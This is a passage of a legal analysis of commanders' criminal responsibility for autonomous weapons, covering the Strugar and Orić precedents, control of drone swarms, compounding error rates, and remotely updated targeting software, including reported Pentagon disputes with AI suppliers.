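Strugar had notice of the shelling by about 7 a.m., when the Yugoslav defence minister, General Veljko Kadijević, told him that European monitors had protested about it. Prosecutors argued that he had notice earlier, because his forces had shelled the Old Town in October and November. Counting only from the minister's call, he had about nine and a half hours to intervene.

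| Step | The drones and the first truck | Dubrovnik |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 seconds | The minister's call at about 7 a.m. |
| Understanding and deciding | 5 seconds | Hours, with direct access to reports from the front |
| Sending the command | 1 second | Working communications, or a staff officer travelling by road |
| Obeying | 0.5 seconds | Time to check compliance and repeat the order |
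| Time available | 8 seconds | About nine and a half hours |

The officer directing the attack, Captain Vladimir Kovačević, was at an observation post overlooking the Old Town. Strugar could contact him directly or through his subordinate Admiral Miodrag Jokić, who commanded the units involved. If Strugar doubted the reports, he could have sent one of his staff to look. The ICTY's trial judges found that he had the material ability "to interrupt and stop that shelling at any time during which it continued".

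The trial judges relied on more than Strugar's rank to find that he could have prevented the attack. He had ordered units to cease fire, moved them between commands, and represented the army in negotiations over Dubrovnik. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the judges had simply equated his position with the ability to prevent the attack. The ICTY (2008) rejected that argument because the judges had relied on examples of him using his powers.

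Existing orders already prohibited fire on the Old Town, and the artillery had ignored similar orders in October and November, which suggested that it might ignore another. But nobody had disciplined the people responsible for the earlier shelling, and the judges thought that a new and specific order would have reinforced the prohibition. There was also evidence from that day that the artillery would obey, since Jokić kept a battery of heavy howitzers from firing despite repeated requests from Kovačević.

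At 11:15 a.m. Strugar ordered a ceasefire, and the shelling slackened. But the order did not reach every artillery unit, and nobody told the infantry on Mount Srđ to stop attacking. Croatian guns kept defending the mountain, and the JNA's artillery was firing heavily again before noon. The infantry did not begin to withdraw until after 2 p.m.

Jokić testified that Strugar had also told him at about 7 a.m. to stop the attack. The trial judges did not believe Strugar had given this order, partly because the attack had continued and a senior naval officer at the observation post had actively supported it. They added that Strugar would still have been liable if he had given the order, since he had failed to make sure that every unit received and obeyed it. The ICTY's appeals judges upheld these findings.

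Hours of continued shelling suggest that nobody gave an effective order to stop. A court should be careful about drawing the same inference from a fast weapon, because a drone may complete its attack in 8 seconds even though the operator did everything possible to stop it. Investigators would need a record of when the operator saw the target, when the stop command left the console and when the drone received it.

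The trial judges convicted Strugar as a superior and sentenced him to eight years in prison, which the appeals judges reduced to seven and a half, according to the ICTY's *Case Information Sheet "Dubrovnik" (IT-01-42) Pavle Strugar*. His case is a strong precedent for holding a commander responsible when an autonomous attack lasts for hours. It offers little help to a prosecutor in a case about only the first truck, because Strugar had time to intervene and the drone's commander did not.

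The judgment is more helpful on what a commander must do when there is time to intervene. The ICTY trial judges said that the duty to prevent begins when a superior knows of a crime or has reasonable grounds to suspect one, and that a superior may not let the crime continue and punish it later. A drone commander who sees the first truck burning and waits for an investigation would breach that duty if the other trucks could still be saved.

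### Slowing the weapon down

When a weapon acts too fast for people to intervene, its designers can slow it down. They can add a mode in which it moves more slowly, a delay before it fires, or an automatic halt after a strike. Each of these can restore a commander's ability to prevent an attack.

ARI wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. In the drone example, a 5-second wait would lengthen the window from 8 seconds to 13, leaving the operator 3.5 seconds to spare. But if a faster drone could destroy the truck in 3 seconds, the same wait would give the operator only 8 seconds, which is again too few. A law meant to preserve human control would do better to specify the total time available than a fixed delay.

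ARI's own reasoning also casts doubt on the 5-second minimum. ARI says that when an engagement lasts 10 seconds or less, an operator cannot process and override a recommendation in time, so the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. It acknowledges that 5 seconds is near the lower limit of what human judgement needs and that operators would also need suitable training and displays. A 5-second minimum may be better than none, but a prosecutor could not assume that a commander who had 5 seconds had a material ability to intervene.

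Delay is most dangerous when the target is an incoming missile. Suppose a missile approaches a ship at 300 metres per second, and the ship's defensive gun can hit it only within 2 kilometres. The gun has about 6.7 seconds to act. If it waits 5 seconds for a person to respond, the missile is only 500 metres away and the gun has 1.7 seconds left. After a longer wait, the missile could easily hit and sink the ship.

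ARI therefore proposes to exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate delay, and to let commanders waive the requirement for other missions if they notify Congress. The exemption makes sense for the ship, but it would probably also cover some uses of Patriot, whose accidents are a large part of ARI's argument for the requirement. A person may need more time to recognise a friendly aircraft than the crew would have if the object were a missile.

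The law lecturer Elliot Winter takes a stricter view in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, calling direct human control of a weapon at all times the safest option. For the ship's gun, that would mean either giving up its automatic mode or naming a controller who has no time to intervene. A more realistic precaution is to use the automatic mode only when missiles are likely and to exclude directions from which friendly or civilian aircraft may come. These limits are set before the attack, so whether they amount to effective control depends on when the law requires control to exist.

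The case for accepting a delay is much stronger when drones are hunting trucks. A truck does not usually threaten to kill the drone's operator within seconds, so waiting mainly means that some lawful targets will escape. That matters in a war, but it is less serious than losing a ship and its crew.

An automatic halt would hinder the attack even less, because it need not delay the first strike. The drones could destroy one truck, then circle until a person had checked the result and allowed them to continue. This would not protect the people in the first truck, but it would give the commander as much time as the drones' batteries allowed to protect the people in the others. A commander who restarted the drones without checking the result could not claim that the weapon had been too fast to stop.

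## Swarms of many units

An operator with three drones can watch each camera feed and call back a drone that heads for the wrong truck, but nobody can do that with three hundred. Commanders of large groups therefore instruct the group as a whole, and software divides the work among the drones. If one drone attacks a civilian convoy, a prosecutor would have to show that control over the group enabled the commander to prevent that drone's strike.

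### What makes a group of drones a swarm

The word "swarm" has no settled meaning. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2020), proposed a working definition in which several robots coordinate their actions to pursue a goal collectively. An attack by many systems that do not coordinate with each other would not meet this definition, and Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, suggests calling it a "proto-swarm".

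By that standard, some of the largest drone attacks of recent years did not involve swarms. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine struck Russian airbases with 117 small drones it had smuggled into Russia. A separate pilot reportedly flew each drone, according to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an essay by Burak Oktenli. Russia sends hundreds of Shahed attack drones at a time, but Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on a Ukrainian defence news site, describes these raids as mass attacks along assigned routes. It finds no public evidence that the Shaheds redistribute targets among themselves when some are lost.

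In a swarm, the drones share data and divide tasks, often by following simple local rules. Suppose each drone must stay 50 metres from its neighbours, move towards any neighbour that reports a vehicle, and leave alone any vehicle that another drone is already attacking. If one drone reports a vehicle on a road, its neighbours approach, their neighbours follow, and soon most of the group is over the road, although no drone was instructed to gather there. An investigator who read one drone's log would learn only that it had moved towards its neighbour, and the log might not show whether the first report was wrong.

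Engineers call such group behaviour emergent. They can check that every drone meets its specification, but Verbruggen warns that this does not show how the group will behave. A commander who has thoroughly tested one drone may therefore know little about how two hundred will behave together.

### Who decides inside the swarm

Verbruggen distinguishes four ways to organise a swarm, two of which use a central planner. Many robotics researchers would not call those two kinds swarms. A swarm's organisation largely determines what a commander can change after launch.

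| Structure | How the drones divide the work | What a commander can change | Main problem for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One leader commands every drone | The leader's plan, and through it any drone's task | The group depends on the leader, and orders are slow to distribute |
| Hierarchical | Tasks pass down through several layers | The whole plan or one branch of it | Each layer adds delay |
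| Distributed, by consensus | The drones vote or bid for tasks | The goal and the voting or bidding rules | People cannot easily see a decision forming |
| Distributed, emergent | Each drone responds to its neighbours | The local rules, or signals to which the drones respond | The combined result is hard to predict |

Distributed swarms are useful to armies because they need less communication with an operator, which helps when an enemy is jamming signals, and because they keep working after the loss of any one drone. But each drone acts on local information, so perhaps no drone has the overall picture a commander would want.

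Designers also choose how a swarm decides to attack. Oktenli's Lieber Institute essay describes three patterns. In small teams, every drone must meet its own targeting threshold, and people record each confirmation. In larger operations, the attack succeeds if enough drones get through, so no one can tell from a single drone's record whether the operation was lawful. In the third pattern, one lead drone decides and the others follow. This makes it easy to trace the decision to one drone, but an enemy who deceives the leader also misdirects every follower.

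Oktenli argues that engineers set these rules before the swarm flies, and that a commander cannot afterwards find a human decision that the design never required. He would therefore have lawyers examine the rules when an army reviews a new weapon. This is sensible, but it understates the commander's part. If a swarm offers several modes, a commander who chooses the one in which no person confirms a target has made a human decision that a court could examine.

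### Why operators influence a swarm instead of steering it

According to Verbruggen, operators have four main ways to control a swarm:

- They can switch between prepared packages of behaviour, which the US Naval Postgraduate School calls playbooks.
- They can change settings, such as the distance between drones. Engineers mostly do this during development because the effects are unpredictable.
- They can control one selected drone, to which the others respond. Continuous remote control requires a fast, steady link.
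- They can alter the surroundings that the drones perceive, for example by placing a virtual beacon that attracts them or a virtual predator that repels them.

Most of these methods work indirectly. Verbruggen writes that an operator cannot "command or program the swarm as such", because only the individual drones physically exist. The operator changes how some of them act or respond, which in turn changes the group's behaviour.

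The number of states a swarm can be in grows very fast with its size. If each drone can be searching, attacking or returning, a swarm of 10 has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations, and a swarm of 20 has about 3.5 billion. Operators struggle to tell what a swarm is doing and to predict how it will respond to a command.

Swarms are also hard to control because they need time to settle after each instruction. Repeated orders to regroup can scatter a partly scattered swarm even further. An operator therefore sometimes does better to wait, which researchers call "neglect benevolence." But an operator watching drones approach a convoy may not have time to wait, and Verbruggen doubts that swarms suit tasks that require constant control or urgent decisions.

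Indirect control only partly resembles the substantial influence that the Čelebići appeals judges found insufficient. A person under someone's influence may refuse to comply, whereas a drone follows its rules, and the operator's difficulty is predicting what two hundred sets of rules will produce together. The judges also said that it does not matter how a superior exercises control. So if placing a virtual predator over a village kept the drones away in 95 of 100 realistic exercises, that would be good evidence of a material ability to protect the village.

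When Verbruggen wrote, most swarms existed only in simulations and laboratories, and she expected operational military swarms to be a few decades away. Ukraine was using small ones in combat within about five years. Her account of the control problems is still useful, but a court would need evidence about the particular system.

### How many drones one person can manage

In research on how people work with robots, fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) estimate it from neglect time and interaction time in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up to that level.

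fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7, because the operator can attend to six other drones while the first works alone.

Seven is an upper limit. The formula assumes identical robots that do not affect one another's performance, but members of a swarm depend on one another by design. When one drone drops out, others change their tasks, so a problem may spread while the operator is dealing with something else. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people can manage. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. By the formula above, an operator who returns to each drone after 30 seconds, when it could safely have worked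 alone for 60, would manage only four drones.

The number of drones one operator can control also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Sixty seconds of neglect may be fine for a drone searching a field. If the drone can strike a truck 8 seconds after selecting it, an operator who wants to prevent mistaken strikes can look away for 8 seconds at most. The formula then gives 1.8, so in practice the operator can control only one drone.

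Operators can manage far more drones by commanding them in groups. The American think tank CNAS (2015) argued that control must shift to the swarm as a whole as numbers grow. If the 10 seconds of attention served a group of 20 drones as well as it served one, the same person could manage seven groups, or 140 drones. But each drone would then get an average of half a second of attention, which is not enough to check what it is about to hit.

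### One person and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this approach outdoors in a programme called OFFSET. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on its final exercise, at a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. In most shifts, one person wore a virtual reality headset and directed a mixture of flying and ground robots, some of them simulated. In the main shifts with a single commander, roughly 80 to 90 of the robots were real. Two commanders shared the final shift, which used 140 real robots and 60 simulated ones.

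The commander usually ordered a task, such as surveying a building, and software chose suitable robots nearby. Sensors on the commander's body measured heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. An algorithm used these readings to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload.

Across 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates were in overload, or about 3 percent. On 16 November, when visitors were watching and the team wanted every available robot moving, 70 of the first 432 estimates were in overload, or about 16 percent. The longest unbroken overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds later that morning, while the commander was trying to work out which robots were still active and which needed new batteries.

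Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes. Their result is impressive, but several features limit what it can show about preventing a crime:

- The study had only two commanders, and both had helped to develop the system.
- The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with average values from a model.
- Printed tags that the robots could easily read represented enemies and non-combatants. Real people and trucks are much harder to identify.
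- A central dispatcher passed the commander's orders to the robots, so the study says less about swarms in which the robots decide among themselves.

The study also measured the commanders' workload, not their ability to catch a wrongful attack. Three minutes of overload is a small part of a long shift, but it is plenty of time for a fast drone to destroy a convoy. The commander's task during the longest overload is also worrying, because finding one stray drone would require knowing what each drone was doing.

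The system let the commander stop a single robot or send it home. But robots sometimes lost contact because they needed a clear line to the base station. On 17 November, network failures disrupted most of the first hour and a half of a shift. A court could infer control over a particular robot only if it was in contact when the commander needed to intervene.

### Swarms in use in 2025 and 2026

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukraine had been making swarm attacks for much of the previous year. Analysts regard these attacks as the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat, according to *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, To Vima's version of the report. The software came from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, which says its drones can decide the order of their attacks and adapt when one has a low battery (Cherevko, 2025, *Ukrainian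 forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*).

These swarms were small. A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the system more than a hundred times, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. Most missions used three drones and some used eight, while tests had reached 25. In August 2026, Militarnyi still considered combat swarms a tactical tool and judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had achieved coordination at scale.

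An operator of three drones may well be able to follow each one. Larger groups raise harder legal questions, and Ukraine has a reason to move towards such groups because it is short of soldiers. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, saves manpower by having one pilot run a raid with five bomber drones.

An operator can control several drones without leaving the final decision to software. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) describes a system for delivering cargo at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system plans routes for the whole group. The operator can switch between drones with one click and flies each one manually only in the last minutes of its mission. If armed drones worked this way, a person would be flying each one when it attacked. However, the drones would have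 to arrive one after another, so they would lose the advantage of striking all at once.

On 2 December 2026 the Finnish company Patria and the AI lab NestAI presented SWARMR, a swarm of reconnaissance and attack drones under one operator. A human approves every engagement, and the drones keep coordinating if the link to the ground drops, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Patria's SWARMR Is a Software Bet, Not an Airframe* (2026). Both can be true only if the drones cannot attack while the link is down, because no approval can reach them. A commander who relied on human approval would want that restriction tested with the radio switched off.

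Russia and Ukraine both use AI-powered drones. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

### How small error rates add up

Suppose each drone in a swarm identifies one target and has a 0.5 percent chance of getting it wrong. That may seem acceptable for a single drone. But if 200 drones make errors independently, the chance that all of them are right is 0.995^200, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one error is about 63 percent.

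That calculation treats the drones like 200 people, each with their own eyes and training. Drones in a swarm usually run the same software, so whatever fools one is likely to fool others that see the same thing. They may also share training data. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting models for swarms on 500,000 hours of footage from Ukraine. If a kind of civilian truck rarely appears in such footage, every drone trained on the footage may fail to recognize that kind of truck.

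The table compares three imaginary swarms of 200 drones. In each, the average drone still has a 0.5 percent chance of error.

| How errors arise | Missions with at least one error | Average errors in those missions |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone errs independently | 63 percent | 1.6 |
| On 1 mission in 100, conditions expose a shared fault and each drone has a 50 percent chance of error | 1 percent | 100 |
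| On 1 mission in 200, every drone makes the same error | 0.5 percent | 200 |

All three swarms make one error per mission on average. When the drones share software, far fewer missions have any errors, but the missions that do are far more destructive. Sharing data can have a similar effect even when the drones run different software, because one drone's false report may send the others to the same truck.

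The pattern of errors affects what a commander can learn from testing. Independent errors would appear in about 32 of 50 test missions, giving the commander clear warning. A fault that appears on 1 mission in 100 would stay hidden through all 50 about 60 percent of the time. A commander could therefore test a swarm conscientiously, see a perfect record and have no notice of a fault that later destroys a convoy.

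With 1,000 independent drones, the chance of at least one error rises to about 99.3 percent. That figure does not by itself establish the virtual certainty that the ICC's rule on intent requires, because a mistaken identification is not necessarily a crime. A general with 100,000 soldiers can also be almost certain that some will commit crimes, but a court would look for information about particular troops or places before convicting the general. The 99.3 percent figure is more useful for asking whether the commander needed 1,000 drones and whether civilians were likely to be where the drones searched.

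### Whether control must reach every drone

Armies had to control large groups long before they had drones. A colonel with 800 soldiers directs most of them through captains and sergeants. The ICTY considered this kind of control when it tried Naser Orić, who led Bosnian forces in Srebrenica, over the mistreatment of Serb detainees.

The appeals judges in Orić held that a superior may exercise control through intermediate subordinates. They called the presence of intermediaries "immaterial as a matter of law" and said the question is whether the superior could prevent or punish the subordinate who was criminally responsible. The judges who tried the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić later relied on the same passage, which appears in the Case Matrix Network's collection. Distance still matters as evidence, because a remote superior may in fact be unable to prevent or punish.

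The trial judges in Orić also accepted that prosecutors may identify perpetrators by their unit. This rule would help a prosecutor who knows that a swarm destroyed the convoy but cannot tell which drone fired. The prosecutor would still have to prove that a crime was committed and that the commander had control over whoever committed it. The appeals judges acquitted Orić in 2008, partly because the trial judges had not established that any of his subordinates was criminally responsible.

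Control must therefore reach the perpetrator, but it can be indirect. If a court accepted machines as subordinates, a commander of 200 drones would need some order that could reach the attacking drone and stop it in time, but not a separate button for each drone.

A lead drone is only slightly like a sergeant. A sergeant can watch one violent soldier, use judgement and be disciplined for failing to pass on an order, whereas a lead drone only does what its software allows. It may be closer to a radio than to an intermediate subordinate, but either way the practical question is whether the order arrives and works. An emergent swarm may have no leader to pass the order on, so the prosecution would have to show that a general command had the same effect.

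A commander can restrict every drone more reliably by setting limits before launch. In his Lieber Institute essay, Michael Carey argues that changing each drone's program separately soon becomes impractical in a fast-moving swarm. A boundary loaded into all 200 drones restricts each one without the operator having to attend to any of them. If a court accepts pre-launch control as effective control, the size of the swarm matters much less.

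Spadaro holds that weapons cannot be subordinates, so the relevant control is the commander's control over the human operator. A swarm does not weaken that control, since one operator is easier to command than 200. But it removes people who could have noticed a mistake. Each of the 117 pilots in Operation Spider's Web could have turned their drone away from a wrong target, while a swarm of the same size might have only one person watching.

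Verbruggen asks whether it is fair to hold operators accountable for a weapon they struggle to control. An operator who could not have prevented a strike has a good defense. A commander who assigns 200 drones to one operator, after exercises have shown that the operator can follow only 20, has a weaker defense, because the commander could have launched fewer drones or provided more operators.

### Recalling the whole swarm to stop one drone

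Suppose one of the 200 drones turns towards the civilian convoy. The operator cannot stop that drone individually but can recall the whole swarm. In principle, this should count as a material ability to prevent the strike, because recalling the swarm also recalls that drone. The Bemba indicators include the authority to withdraw forces at any moment, which does not require a commander to be able to withdraw soldiers individually.

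A recall would end the mission for the other 199 drones, perhaps while soldiers on the ground depended on them. This affects whether the recall was a reasonable measure, but not whether the commander was able to order it. In the 2018 Bemba judgment, the ICC's appeals judges said that commanders may consider the effect on operations and choose the least disruptive measure, provided they can reasonably expect it to work. If a recall was the only measure that could work, a commander could not defend choosing a milder one that was sure to fail. A court might still excuse a commander who kept the drones in the air because a recall would have left a platoon to be overrun.

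The recall also works only if someone notices one wrong movement among 200 and the order takes effect before the strike. Some researchers cited by Verbruggen think it may be difficult to abort an emergent swarm's mission once the swarm behaves dangerously.

A swarm's average recall rate can overstate a commander's chance of stopping a stray drone. Suppose a recall brings back 196 of 200 drones in exercises, a rate of 98 percent. A drone that later heads for a convoy may be doing so because it has lost contact and is using an old target list, in which case it probably won't receive the recall either. Exercises would be better evidence if they tested the recall on drones that had already gone astray.

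Stopping a single drone does not always stop an attack, because other members of the swarm take over when one fails. If the operator calls back a drone approaching a truck, the software may assign the truck to a neighbouring drone. The operator needs a command that cancels the truck as a target for the entire swarm.

A recall is most useful when the drones share a fault. If ten drones have mistaken refugees' trucks for military vehicles, the other 190 may be about to do the same, and the obvious response is to recall them all. The commander then has notice and, if the recall works and some drones have yet to strike, a material ability to prevent further attacks. When the error is isolated, a commander who can only recall the whole swarm may hesitate to abandon the mission over one doubtful truck. Cancelling only that target would barely affect the mission. A commander who had this option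 but left it switched off would find it hard to argue that saving the truck meant sacrificing the whole operation.

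## Software that others update remotely

Drones in a fleet usually run the same software, and the people who write it may work for a company rather than for the commander. If they change it after the commander has tested the drones, the drones may attack things they would have left alone in the tests. The commander then still decides when and where the drones fly, but not what they treat as a target.

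### How new software reaches a weapon

People can change a weapon's targeting software in three main ways. They can replace the model, the trained program that classifies objects from sensor data. They can edit the target library, which lists the kinds of object the weapon may attack. Or they can adjust settings, such as the confidence level required for an attack. Training a new model may take months, but changing a setting can take seconds.

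A technician can load an update from a laptop or memory card while the weapon is on the ground. If the weapon has a network connection, a server can send the update to a whole fleet at once, perhaps in flight. Careful developers sign each update with a cryptographic key so that the weapon rejects software from anyone else, but a signed update may still be unsafe.

The powers to send, approve, refuse and reverse an update may belong to four different people. A contractor may send it and an office in the capital may approve it for the whole fleet, while the commander in the field only receives a notice. Refusing works only before installation, and reversing an update afterwards requires a stored copy of the old version and someone with permission to restore it.

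An update that lowers a weapon's overall error rate can still make it more dangerous in a particular place. Suppose a new model halves the overall error rate, from 2 percent to 1 percent, but raises the rate for flatbed trucks from 1 percent to 10 percent. This can happen if flatbeds make up only a twentieth of the vehicles in the developer's tests. The contractor could honestly announce a better model, but a convoy of refugees on flatbeds would be in much greater danger.

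### Two arrangements from 2026

Two arrangements between American AI companies and the Pentagon divide these powers in different ways. Both concern general AI services rather than fielded weapons.

The Pentagon has used Anthropic's model Claude to analyse data, write memos and help generate battle plans. According to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), government lawyers argued in March that the company could disrupt military operations by cutting off access or sending harmful updates. Anthropic's representative replied that its staff could not log into a military system to change or disable the models during an operation, and that the company could provide updates only with the government's approval. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company added in an April court filing that the Pentagon could test the models before deploying them, and that Anthropic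 had no visibility into them afterwards.

If Anthropic's filing is accurate, the supplier can write an update but cannot impose it. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since it was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. But the filing concerned Claude's use in the Pentagon's own classified networks (Newsday, 2026), where the government should be able to check the claim.

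OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) describes a larger continuing role for the company. Its models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates. OpenAI also keeps "running and updating classifiers", which help it verify that the military stays within agreed limits. The company says it is not putting its models on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field, where someone might use them in autonomous lethal weapons.

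If a commander's drones relied on a cloud service like this, the supplier could change the service without installing anything on the drones, and the commander would have no old version to restore. The commander could still stop using the service, but that might mean grounding the drones.

### A threshold changed overnight

Suppose the drones' software gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles a military vehicle. The drones attack anything that scores at least 0.90, and the commander has tested them at that setting for a week. Other units complain that the drones miss camouflaged vehicles, so a contractor lowers the threshold to 0.70 for the whole fleet at 2 a.m., four hours before the commander launches.

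The table shows what this could do in an area with 20 military vehicles and 80 civilian trucks, using made-up error rates.

| | Threshold of 0.90 | Threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles selected | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Civilian trucks wrongly selected, on average | 0.8 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Civilian share of all selected vehicles | 5 percent | 31 percent |
| Chance of selecting at least one truck in a convoy of ten | 10 percent | 65 percent |

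The last row assumes that the software judges each truck independently. If the trucks look alike, it may well select all of them or none.

The contractor has solved the problem that the other units complained about, since the drones now find four more military vehicles. But they also select ten times as many civilian trucks. The commander's search area, time limit and permitted target type have not changed, but the software now counts more objects as a "military vehicle", so the limit on target type is now much looser than it looks.

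### What the commander could have done in the morning

The commander's liability depends on what the commander knew at 6 a.m. and which options were still available.

| The commander's position | Way to prevent the attack | Main question for a court |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reported the update | Keep the drones on the ground | Should the commander have checked the software version? |
| Knew of the update and could only ground the drones | Keep them on the ground | Was cancelling the mission a reasonable thing to expect? |
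| Knew in advance and could refuse the update | Refuse it and fly the tested version | Why did the commander accept it? |
| Knew of the update and could restore the old version | Restore it before launch | Why did the commander not restore it? |

The commander could have grounded the drones in all four situations. If a court accepts the decision to launch as an exercise of effective control, the contractor's power over the software does not remove that control. The commander's other powers still make prevention easier, and so make a failure to prevent harder to excuse.

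A commander who did not know about the update has the best defence, though it concerns knowledge rather than control. A court applying the Rome Statute's "should have known" standard might still ask why the commander had not checked the version number, especially if the contractor often updated the software at night.

A notice of an update is useful only if it explains the change. A notice that read "Improved detection of camouflaged vehicles" would be true but would give the commander little reason to worry. A notice that the threshold had fallen from 0.90 to 0.70, and that the drones would probably select far more civilian trucks as targets, would be hard to ignore.

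A commander who cannot restore the old version may face a painful choice about grounding the drones if soldiers are relying on them. But that commander can often still launch them with tighter limits, for example by excluding the roads or shortening the mission. A commander who can restore the old version in twenty minutes has the weakest excuse, because that version has already passed a week of tests and can be used for the mission.

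If the contractor instead lowers the threshold at 6:30, when the drones are already in the air, the commander can no longer prevent the attack by refusing to launch. The commander needs a working recall command and enough time to use it. The contractor may be better placed to stop the drones, since it has just updated them in flight.

### Limits on automatic updates

Refusing every update would not be safe either. Buchan and Tsagourias imagine an update that helps a weapon distinguish more accurately between military and civilian computer networks. If a commander has access to the update but does not install it, and the weapon then attacks a civilian network, they think a court could say that the commander should have known the outdated weapon was more likely to do so.

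Commanders may also authorise updates to install themselves. Buchan and Tsagourias accept this but say commanders must limit the types of update they authorise in advance and exclude any that could compromise the weapon's ability to comply with the law of war.

That is the right aim but hard to put into practice, because the commander may not know which updates those are. A contractor might class a new threshold as a minor configuration change, although it could do more harm than an entirely new model. A safer rule would let corrections to terrain maps, for example, install automatically but require approval for anything that affects which targets the weapon selects. The commander would also need time to review test results, since approving an unexplained update at 5:55 is not much better than letting it install itself.

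The Cove notes that scholars are still debating whether a major update requires a new legal review of the weapon.

### Programmers as possible superiors

Buchan and Tsagourias treat programmers as intermediaries between a commander and a subordinate. In their account of the Bemba trial judgment, intermediaries who prevent a commander from exercising control are a sign that the commander lacks it. Whether programmers prevent this control depends largely on whether they belong to the chain of command.

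Programmers inside the chain of command normally strengthen the commander's control, because they keep the weapon working, report on what it does and adjust it on request. Buchan and Tsagourias think the programmers' work would interrupt that control only in exceptional circumstances. They also think such programmers are very unlikely to have effective control themselves. A programmer does not decide when to deploy or withdraw the weapon, which targets have priority or what the mission is for, and so has at most influence.

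Buchan and Tsagourias say that programmers outside the chain of command can count as commanders in some circumstances, because the law recognises authority that exists only in practice. In their example, a programmer determines how a weapon operates by giving it a set of scenarios in advance, while a commander decides when and how to use it and relies on the programming without questioning it. Both may then have effective control over the weapon.

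They describe this joint control as very exceptional and limit it to the programmer who makes the final decisions, excluding manufacturers, developers, junior programmers and the officials who authorise a weapon for military use. In the threshold case, the engineer who chose 0.70 might therefore be a superior, but the employee who typed it in would not be.

One objection is that an outside programmer does not plan operations either. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that programmers inside the chain of command lack effective control for this reason, so it is odd that an outsider who does the same work might have it. They reply that authority can be de facto, but this only partly answers the objection. As Mucić's case shows, even a programmer without a title needs powers substantially similar to those of an appointed commander.

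A better way to distinguish programmers is by whose decision takes effect. If the army can reject the threshold of 0.70, the engineer has only proposed it. If the engineer can impose it on drones in flight and nobody in the army can reverse it, the engineer has real power over the attack, whatever their formal position. On this approach, a military programmer who could do the same would have just as much power as an outsider.

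Even the power to update a weapon's software remotely may not make an engineer a superior. The tribunals also require a hierarchy between the superior and the perpetrator, and an engineer in an office is not obviously senior to a drone or its crew. Spadaro goes further and holds that people who develop, program or operate autonomous weapons are not the superiors of those weapons.

She does accept that programmers can be subordinates. If a programmer commits a crime by deliberately setting the software to attack civilians, the programmer's superior may be liable for failing to prevent or punish it. That superior might be a company manager, who would benefit from the Rome Statute's more lenient knowledge rule for civilian superiors.

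### When several people control the same weapon

If only one person could have effective control, the commander might avoid liability by arguing that the contractor controlled the software, and the contractor might avoid it by arguing that the commander controlled the mission.

The ICTY rejected that premise for human subordinates. In Blaškić, the trial judges held that more than one person may be responsible for the same subordinate's crime. In Naletilić and Martinović, the trial judges said that when two superiors commanded a perpetrator, both may be responsible. The Case Matrix Network's collection includes both rulings.

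In the Prlić case, lawyers for Milivoj Petković, one of Prlić's co-defendants, tried a more sophisticated version of the argument. They said two chains of command had existed side by side, which made it impossible to determine who had effective control over the perpetrators. The trial judges disagreed, holding that one superior's responsibility does not release another.

These rulings prevent the commander and the contractor from using each other as an excuse, but a prosecutor must still prove that each accused had effective control. Suppose the contractor could change the threshold but could not stop a drone or see where it was, and the commander could stop the drone but did not know about the change. Together they could have saved the convoy, but a court could not convict them both on the basis of their combined powers.

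An intermediary's involvement can also help to prove control, since a superior may exercise control through other people. If the contractor has carried out nineteen of the commander's last twenty requests within an hour, the commander probably controls the software through the contractor. If the contractor usually takes a week, or refuses because other customers prefer the new setting, its involvement may instead prevent the commander from controlling the software, though the commander can still keep the drones on the ground.

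### Perišić and the power of a supplier

The closest precedent for a powerful supplier is the case of Perišić, the Yugoslav army's top officer from 1993 to 1998. His army supported a Serb force in Bosnia and another in Croatia. It sent them ammunition, fuel, spare parts and technical help. It also lent them officers, whom it continued to pay through two administrative units called personnel centres.

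In 2011 the trial judges convicted Perišić of aiding and abetting crimes in Sarajevo and Srebrenica, according to ICTY's *Tribunal convicts Momčilo Perišić for crimes in Bosnia and Herzegovina and Croatia* (2011). They sentenced him to 27 years in prison, with the presiding judge dissenting from the convictions. But they did not find that he had effective control over the Yugoslav officers serving in Bosnia, even though the army there largely depended on the help he oversaw.

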